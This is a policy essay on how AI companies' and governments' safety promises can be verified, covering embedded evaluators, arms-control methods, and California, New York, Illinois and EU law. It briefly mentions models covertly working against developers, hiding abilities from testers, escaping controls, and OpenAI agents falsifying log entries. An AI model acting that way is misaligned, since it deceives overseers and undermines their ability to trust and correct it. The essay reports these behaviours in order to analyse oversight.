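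Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR explained that its own was higher because it included unreleased models. An outsider using only public information could not have included them.

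*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

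According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR took her colleagues' report as a sign that Anthropic had already crossed the line. The estimate is a good reason to stop relying on the company's August claim, but it does not settle the matter, because its range includes values well below 2 and it describes October rather than August.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, and METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger. That is a reasonable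 defence of withholding the causes of the speed-up, but a third party under a confidentiality agreement could still check METR's reasoning without the details becoming public.

### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside tester who works inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to give these evaluators "employee-like access" so they could verify whether the companies follow their safety practices and commitments. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The two companies have since carried out their pledges very differently.

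Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the arrangement has three tiers of evaluator, and that only those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. A favourable review from that tier is weaker evidence than the same review from METR, because Anthropic could have blocked publication of an unfavourable one.

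OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms. The table compares two of these engagements with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
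| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up planned |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Only pre-approved staff, unless OpenAI agrees to more | Selected models, documents and researchers |
| Publication | No company veto; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

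OpenAI's other two assessors are METR, which will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader task. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to consultancy than to auditing.

thezvi points out that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, although Amodei had presented this as a main purpose of embedded evaluators. OpenAI has promised valuable research, but not the compliance review an observer would need to confirm a progress claim. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. If OpenAI also presents the four firms as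 the external auditor it is due to hire by 31 December, it will need to say which of them assesses whether its controls work as a whole.

Critics focused on access to people. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors published support much of the criticism.

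OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. It also has a procedure for information that assessors learn informally. If an employee tells Apollo that her team skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because readers can see where to look further, but it works only if employees are willing to talk.

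### Objections to outside auditors

An auditor has a reason to please a company that pays it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR avoids fees and relies on donations, and it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator funded by donations still needs an invitation, and the company decides whom to invite. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor at level 3, but not at levels 1 and 2, the only levels they considered feasible in the near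 term.

There are also few qualified people. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He warned that they would find real problems where they had time to look, and that the rest would be "sampling error dressed up as assurance". The sampling example supports part of his argument, because a small team that chooses its own sample will probably find a frequent violation but miss a rare one. Its findings are still useful if it publishes what it examined and how it chose. Money is probably not the obstacle, since Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, about a thousand times the estimated cost of a level 2 audit.

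Companies also worry about theft, because each outsider with access gives spies another way in. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic, and by letting only some of the team see the most sensitive material. The risk of theft justifies rules about where auditors work, but it doesn't justify letting a company veto whom they interview.

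OpenAI is right that there are no agreed standards for embedded assessment. This makes it hard to judge whether a company's safeguards are adequate, but a reviewer can still check whether the company complied with its own framework. People can also agree on rules for evaluators before they agree on how safe a model should be. In October METR proposed that companies allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and limits on access.

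Leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. That authority can fine and expel brokers, and a government agency supervises it. A standards body without such powers could define a proper test, but a company that failed it could still release its model.

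Brundage and colleagues propose a different institution, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. Common tests let observers compare companies, while supervision would make it riskier for an auditor to approve a client it should have failed.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults in models but cannot change companies' behaviour on their own. She wants an obligation to fix those faults and a clear statement of who is responsible. Lawmakers could create that obligation by making audits mandatory. Without it, a company can carry on unchanged even after an audit establishes that its claim is false.

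### What happened in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care a few years after a 1984 gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt the programme's principles and management codes on safety and pollution, but for years they assessed their own progress, with no outside verification and no explicit penalty for falling short.

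*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied the results using the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the US government, which covered both members and non-members from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than was usual in their industry were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and by the paper's estimates they improved more slowly.

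A heavily polluting company may join Responsible Care to improve or to benefit from the programme's reputation, and the emissions figures suggest that reputation mattered more. This is evidence against relying on self-reports. It does not show that auditors would have fixed the programme, because Responsible Care lacked both penalties and outside checks, and the study cannot separate their effects. The association later required members to obtain outside certification, but only after the period King and Lenox examined.

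The programme could be judged only because a law made companies outside it report the same figures as those inside it. AI has no comparable record. Auditors at the six companies that signed the White House accord may be able to tell whether each company's controls work, but without a baseline and figures from other developers, they cannot tell whether the accord improved those controls.

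## What verification between states requires

Unlike a company that hires an auditor, a government that claims to have kept an AI safety promise has usually not agreed to let anyone look at its files. The party most eager to check is often a rival that would also like to see its secrets. So far no government has publicly verified another's promise on AI. The best evidence on how to do so comes from arms control and from proposals to adapt its methods.

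### How arms control does it

Arms control treaties often start with declarations, in which each side tells the other what it holds and where. Each side then looks for discrepancies from outside, mostly by satellite, and some treaties also allow inspections. Under New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, for example to count the warheads on a missile that the inspectors had picked. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests the treaty as a precedent for data centres because the inspectors had a narrow task, counting specific hardware. But inspections last only as long as both sides want them. The New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

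No treaty can guarantee that every violation will be detected. Paul Nitze, an American negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that the United States needed only to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses similar thresholds. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much within a month if the material is ready for use in a weapon. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's tools one by one with the needs of AI governance.

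Wasil and colleagues want checks on AI to give "early and reliable warning signs", meaning that they would very probably detect a violation before it brought a meaningful advantage. Governments would first have to agree on how much computing power is significant and how long a response takes. Suppose a forbidden training run takes three months and the other side needs one month to respond. Checks must find the run within two months of its start. If inspectors come once a year, a state could start the run the day after they leave and finish about nine months before they return.

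### A promise without checks

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The convention has no inspectors and did not require members to list their weapons. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators accepted this partly because many officials thought such weapons had little military value, and because the United States had already given up its own.

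The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work was done at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the plant within a year, but the United States had no right to visit it, and some Western scientists found the meat story plausible.

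An insider did much more to expose the programme than any outside observation had. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. American and British experts visited several sites in 1991, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force. American and Russian scientists later established that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on one day.

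Iraq's case suggests that inspectors would not have caught the Soviet Union early. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more access in Iraq than any treaty would have given them, and the government still denied having an offensive biological programme until 1995. The inspectors challenged that denial with suppliers' records, which showed that Iraq had imported tonnes more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could have used.

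A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and a chip can train a medical model or a dangerous one, so it makes sense to count inputs as well as examine outputs. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent years negotiating an inspection protocol. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets. Both objections also apply to inspecting AI.

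### Five kinds of evidence

The main proposals differ in how they sort the options. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, grouped by whose permission each needs, and explain how a cheat might evade each one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, start from three possible goals, such as confirming that nobody is carrying out a very large training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, propose six largely independent layers of checks. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rate whole types of agreement by how well states could verify them. Together they offer five kinds of evidence:

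| Evidence | What it observes | What it would miss | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | How many chips a country has and where they are | What the chips compute; smuggled chips | The size and rough location of a country's computing | Counting by hand is possible now; remote location checks are new |
| Records of computing use | Which models the chips trained or ran, and for how long | Undeclared sites; work small enough to hide in the margin of error | Code, data and models, unless both sides use sealed systems | Mostly needs years of research |
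| On-site inspection | Hardware, logs and working practices at one place | Other places; events between visits; doctored logs | Site layout, equipment and anything else inspectors see | Possible now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and practices that nobody wrote down | Violations by a few loyal people | Whatever the person knows | Possible now, with uncertain results |
| Intelligence | Construction, heat, power use, purchases, sometimes private messages | Most details of what the chips compute | The accuser's own sources, if it publishes its evidence | In use now |

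Remote location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a question that can be answered only with the chip's secret key, and times the reply. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal cannot have travelled farther than that each way. A slow answer does not show that the chip is far away, because a nearby chip can also reply late. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as novel but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive. It recommends using American export enforcement to try out checks that a treaty might need later.

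To find out what the chips are used for, Scher and Thiergart propose that a data centre register the jobs its chips run and that the verifier re-run part of this work in a facility both governments trust. The two sides then work out whether enough chip time remains unexplained for a forbidden training run. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 5% leaves 5,000 unaccounted for, and Scher and Thiergart give a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could contribute to a large run spread over several places.

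Such records would include a country's most valuable models, so Harack and colleagues suggest a way to check them without revealing them. The data centre produces a cryptographic commitment for each file, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but stops matching if anyone alters the file. The owner later loads the real files into a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected. Software there compares the files with the codes, tests them against the rules and reports only whether they comply. Nobody has built the neutral data centre. Some recent chips can already do sealed computing of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that they could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

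Inspection needs no new technology, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it "currently deployable" but too labour-intensive for continuous monitoring. Cameras and tamper-evident seals can cover some of the time between visits, as they do at nuclear sites. An inspector who only counts chips learns little about the software. If she also reads the code, she will remember some of it, and Harack and colleagues point out that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped.

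Interviews are less useful when few people know about a violation. Baker and colleagues call interviews simple and well precedented, but their value also depends on how well those people lie, and some will be too frightened to speak. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, because a determined state could block its workers from contacting a foreign authority.

Intelligence agencies can look for data centres through the heat they give off and the power they draw. A state that wanted to cheat could try to hide one by building it underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water or putting it inside a power station. Customs records might reveal large purchases of chips, but not chips that a country makes for itself.

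Baker and colleagues stress that a verifier must both check declared computing and rule out undeclared computing. Suppose inspections would catch 90% of violations at known sites, but intelligence would find only 20% of those at hidden sites. A state that wanted to cheat would sensibly use a hidden site, so the system would catch only 20% of violations. Better inspections would not raise that figure, though a good whistleblower programme might.

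### How soon useful checks are possible

Scher and Thiergart think that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon, mainly because access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors can visit a data centre long before anyone has designed a tamper-proof chip. Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash programme could make a few key data centres checkable in about a year, and that a broader system would take one to three years of intense work. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can split training across small sites and states want to check even military uses. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

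The same researchers make much of the case against. Scher and Thiergart write that the vast majority of the approaches they cover need years of research first. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around checks built into or attached to chips until engineers solve a long list of problems. They also limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on ordinary computing. They concede that a leading model may be dangerous even when run on a smaller scale.

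Better software can also reduce the number of chips a project needs until it falls below any fixed limit. Suppose that training a certain dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and that improved methods halve the number every year. After three years it takes 1,250, and a treaty that monitors only larger projects no longer covers it. A trained model is also a file that a spy or an employee can copy. Newer work tries to cover more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) deals with limits on research itself, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers enforcement as well as verification.

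How well states can verify a promise depends a lot on what it covers. The largest training runs need many chips and a lot of power, so the optimists are probably right that governments could check a limit on them, at least roughly, within a few years. Their case is weaker for promises about how a model behaves or what a small team does with it, where a verifier would face the same difficulty as with biological weapons. Their timelines also assume that governments will let inspectors in, but neither the Paris Declaration nor the published outcomes of the US–China talks give one government the right to inspect another.

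### Four current promises, ranked

A promise is easier to check when keeping it produces something to examine, and when showing that thing gives away little. On that basis, the four promises that recur in the texts and announcements of autumn 2026 rank as follows, from most to least checkable:

| Promise | What another government could check with existing means, given cooperation | What would escape it |
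|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing models before release | Whether a test report existed before the release date and covered the same model | Poor tests; models that a company uses only internally |
| 2. Being able to shut models down | Whether operators can stop a named system at a named site | Copies elsewhere; unwillingness to use the switch |
| 3. Warning of incidents | Whether the channel works, and whether known incidents came through it | Incidents that never became public |
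| 4. Human control of military decisions | Published rules, and little else | What happens in operations |

**Testing before release** comes first because a release has a public date. Before that date, a developer could send the other government one commitment for the model and another for its test report. After the release, the developer would hand over the report, and the other government would check that both codes match. If the developer publishes the model's weights, as several leading Chinese companies do, anyone could calculate the model's code from the public file. If customers can only reach the model online, somebody has to confirm that the model in service is the one the testers examined, which Scher and Thiergart list among the main difficulties of checking tests.

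Matching codes would show that a test took place but not that it was a good test. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluating models is still at an early stage, and a model might also hide its abilities from testers.

Some of the evidence already exists in China. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains that some AI services need a security assessment before launch and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. These rules cover public services, so they could miss a model that a company keeps for itself. In the United States, money is a constraint. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main federal testing centre at 15 million dollars, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart.

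A government can also demonstrate **the ability to shut models down**. Inspectors could choose a system, watch its operators stop it and see the power use fall. This ranks second because it requires letting foreign inspectors into a data centre, while a test report can be emailed. The drill would cover only the copies at that site and couldn't show that managers would switch off a profitable model in a crisis.

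A switch that several governments could use would be much harder to agree on. Harack and colleagues point out that a rival could misuse it in a war or for commercial advantage. They add that if small groups of states could block its use, governments might rarely use it. They rate agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies as unverifiable today and "maybe" verifiable after five years of serious effort.

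**Warning of incidents** is partly easy to verify. Each government can check that the channel works by sending test messages, as Washington and Moscow have done every hour on their hotline. According to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel between the United States and China was not yet operational in mid-November, and senior officials were mostly contacting each other directly.

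It is hard to prove that a state's reports leave nothing out. In 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster until detectors in Sweden picked up the fallout, and Harack and colleagues cite the case as a reason not to rely on states to report. If an AI system escapes its controls inside a company and staff catch it there, other states have no equivalent of fallout to detect. An incident with an outside victim, like the break-in at Hugging Face, is harder to hide.

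A government may also fail to pass on a warning because it never heard about the incident. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that oversight in China is split among several agencies. Either government could honestly say that it had shared every incident it knew of, even if companies had not reported most incidents to it.

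**Human control of military decisions** is the hardest commitment to verify, and better technology may not help much. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious work. An inspector could examine a drone to confirm that its AI cannot fire the weapon, but few armed forces would agree to this because almost any detail of the design could help an enemy defeat the drone. The owner could also change the software after the inspection, or have a computer elsewhere send the firing signal that was supposed to come from a person.

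Harack and colleagues discuss a less intrusive option in which armed forces log how they use their weapons and commit to those logs as they go. After a war, neutral examiners could open the logs and check them against the codes. This might deter some abuses, but it fails Nitze's standard because the proof would come long after anyone could respond.

The two governments would first need to specify what they promised. Bessent's wording, as The Straits Times reported it, leaves open which military actions count as "major", so even a verifier with full access would not know which decisions to examine. The quickest improvement would be for each government to publish its rules on which decisions need human approval and who must give it. Each could then at least compare the other's later conduct with a written promise.

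## What legal duties add to voluntary promises

Governments cannot yet inspect AI laboratories in other countries, but they can require companies in their own territory to produce evidence. Lawmakers can let a company choose its own safety promises and then require it to publish them, hand over records and hire an auditor. They can also penalise it for lying about whether it kept those promises, and protect employees who report a breach. Three American states have passed laws that do several of these things, and the European Union has given a regulator the power to examine models directly.

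### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, meaning those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under section 22757.12, large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident in which a model helps make a weapon, commits a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escapes control. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including risk thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights. The company still sets its own thresholds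 and decides what to do when a model crosses one. The act thus makes the Seoul promise to publish a framework a legal duty for these developers, and also requires them to follow their frameworks.

A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. xAI and Google DeepMind did not do this when they weakened their frameworks in 2025. A company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new model, summarising its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a company meets this requirement if its model card already discloses this information.

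That deadline would have shortened the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released weeks before publishing its model card. But the act does not count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and a company could try to claim that exception for an "experimental" release. The act doesn't count internal use as deployment either. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the public has no right to see them.

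For progress claims, the most useful provision is the ban on "materially false or misleading" statements. It covers what developers say about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, what they say about following their own frameworks. It isn't limited to official documents, so it could reach a blog post or an interview. If a company voluntarily announces that it has run every test in its framework when it skipped four, the state can now penalise it for the announcement as well as for the skipped tests. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

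Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Legislators lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption before the bill passed, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, and the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is hurt. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The best counterargument is that the act also covers models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and some of OpenAI's agents had falsified log entries. Outsiders can't see how a company resolved such a question, because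 incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report, but it will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code protects whistleblowers who work on critical safety risks. A developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, and may not retaliate if they do. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. An engineer who notices a skipped test but doesn't work on critical safety risks has to rely on the state's general whistleblower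 law.

### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the governor thought the original lacked "adequate specificity". The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows California's text closely. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the state's governor signed on 6 July 2026, also follows California's text closely.

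| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Published framework | § 22757.12(a) | § 1421(1) | Section 10(a) |
| Ban on false statements | § 22757.12(e) | § 1421(4) | Section 10(f) |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days (§ 22757.13) | 72 hours (§ 1422) | 72 hours (section 15) |
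| Whistleblower protection | Labor Code § 1107.1 | None in the act | Section 20 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year (section 10(d)) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation (§ 22757.15) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (§ 1427) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (section 25) |

Summaries of these laws go out of date quickly. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, give New York's threshold for a catastrophe as 100 people, but the rewritten act sets it at 50. They also note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws regulating AI developers. Congress could override all three state laws.

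New York's wording is slightly stricter than that of California and Illinois. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while the other two states require only a description of how the company "approaches" each one. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write regulations and require further reporting, so the state can fill gaps without passing another law.

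Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and describe what she reviewed and how. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

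The audit is a review of compliance, not adequacy, and the company chooses and pays the auditor. The act does not define "financial interest", which clearly covers owning shares but may not cover a joint business group like the one Anthropic has with Accenture. State officials can ask for the auditor's report, but the company may redact trade secrets from their copy too. The audit covers section 10, while the duty to report incidents is in section 15, so an auditor could do everything the act requires without checking whether the company had concealed an incident.

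The penalties may also be too low. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit thorough enough to sample a company's logs costs about $1 million or more. The maximum fine for failing to have an audit is $1 million for a first violation, so a company that cared only about money might skip the first audit but not the second.

California's two laws of 2026, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September, deal with auditors but don't require developers to hire one. SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists as chapter 179 of that year's laws, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, with requirements on expertise, methods and independence. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. A version of the bill on CalMatters would forbid auditors to negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and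 would let the state remove auditors who break the rules from the registry. A registry would help observers check a claim that "an independent auditor" examined a company by letting them look up the auditor's name.

The announcement of SB 813 from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls it the first such AI safety law in the nation. Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier, so the claim is true only if it refers to voluntary schemes.

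### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute, which concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in early February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for extra safeguards against a model that deceives its developer, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place.

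OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model lacked that ability. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. It also said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

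Any outsider can join the argument about wording, since the framework and the safety report are both public. OpenAI has a defence if the safety report only explained what the framework already meant, but if it changed the meaning, OpenAI should have published a modified framework with a justification. The argument about autonomy depends on OpenAI's internal tests, and an outsider can only assess the company's description of them.

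Ambiguity in a safety framework helps a company more against a charge of making false statements than against a charge of failing to follow the framework. SB 53's good-faith exemption applies to false statements, so OpenAI could invoke it if the state challenged its claim to have complied. The law has no such exemption for failing to follow the framework itself. A court would have to decide what the framework required, and a company that wrote the text alone would have a weak case for reading unclear passages in its own favor.

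No court has done so, as far as is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and nobody else can sue under the act. The Midas Project can now allege that OpenAI broke the law, whereas before 2026 it could only have given the company a bad grade, but it still can't compel an answer. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little, letting a company pick its own plan and change it as needed.

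### The EU AI Act

The EU regulates what developers do as well as what they say about it. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to document them. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

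A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, details how companies can meet their legal duties. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply, and others must show this some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The code requires signatories whose models carry systemic risk to write a safety framework and send it to the Commission's AI Office. Mistral, which never published the framework it promised at Seoul, may therefore have to send one to the AI Office, although the public might see only a summary.

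The code also calls for earlier warnings than California does. Signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, with access that may include the source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 93 lets it require safeguards or have a model withdrawn. Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and also apply to misleading answers. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

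These powers come closer to verification than anything in the state laws, because the Commission can choose what to examine. But although the Commission must tell the company the purpose and deadline of an Article 91 request, it has no duty to tell the public about the request. So the absence of a published request doesn't show whether the Commission made one. If a company says that it is "cooperating fully with the AI Office", an observer can ask whether it has received an Article 91 request, on what date and about which model.

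### Older laws against deception

In the United States, companies could be liable for false safety claims long before any AI statute existed. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC must show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions, but not that the company meant to lie.

The FTC built its privacy enforcement on the ban on deceptive practices. Many companies had no general federal duty to publish a privacy policy, but the FTC treated breaking a published one as deception. Facebook settled such a case in 2012, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so most of the financial risk comes from a second offence.

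The agency has applied the same rule to claims about AI products. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, although testing put its accuracy at 53%. A consumer choosing a detector cares about its accuracy. It would be harder to show that someone choosing a chatbot relied on a statement about bioweapons tests, so Section 5 suits promises to ordinary users better than promises about catastrophic risks.

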